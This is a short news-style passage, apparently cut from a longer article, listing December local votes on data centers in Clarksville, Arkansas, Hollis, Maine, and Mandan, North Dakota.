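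Four more measures were due in December. Clarksville, Arkansas, had two votes scheduled for 1 December on up to $55 billion in bonds to finance data center equipment and land. Hollis, Maine, votes on 8 December on a 180-day moratorium that would apply even to data centers of 2,500 square feet, about the size of a large house. Mandan, North Dakota, votes a week later on whether to ban data centers that would draw 25 MW or more.
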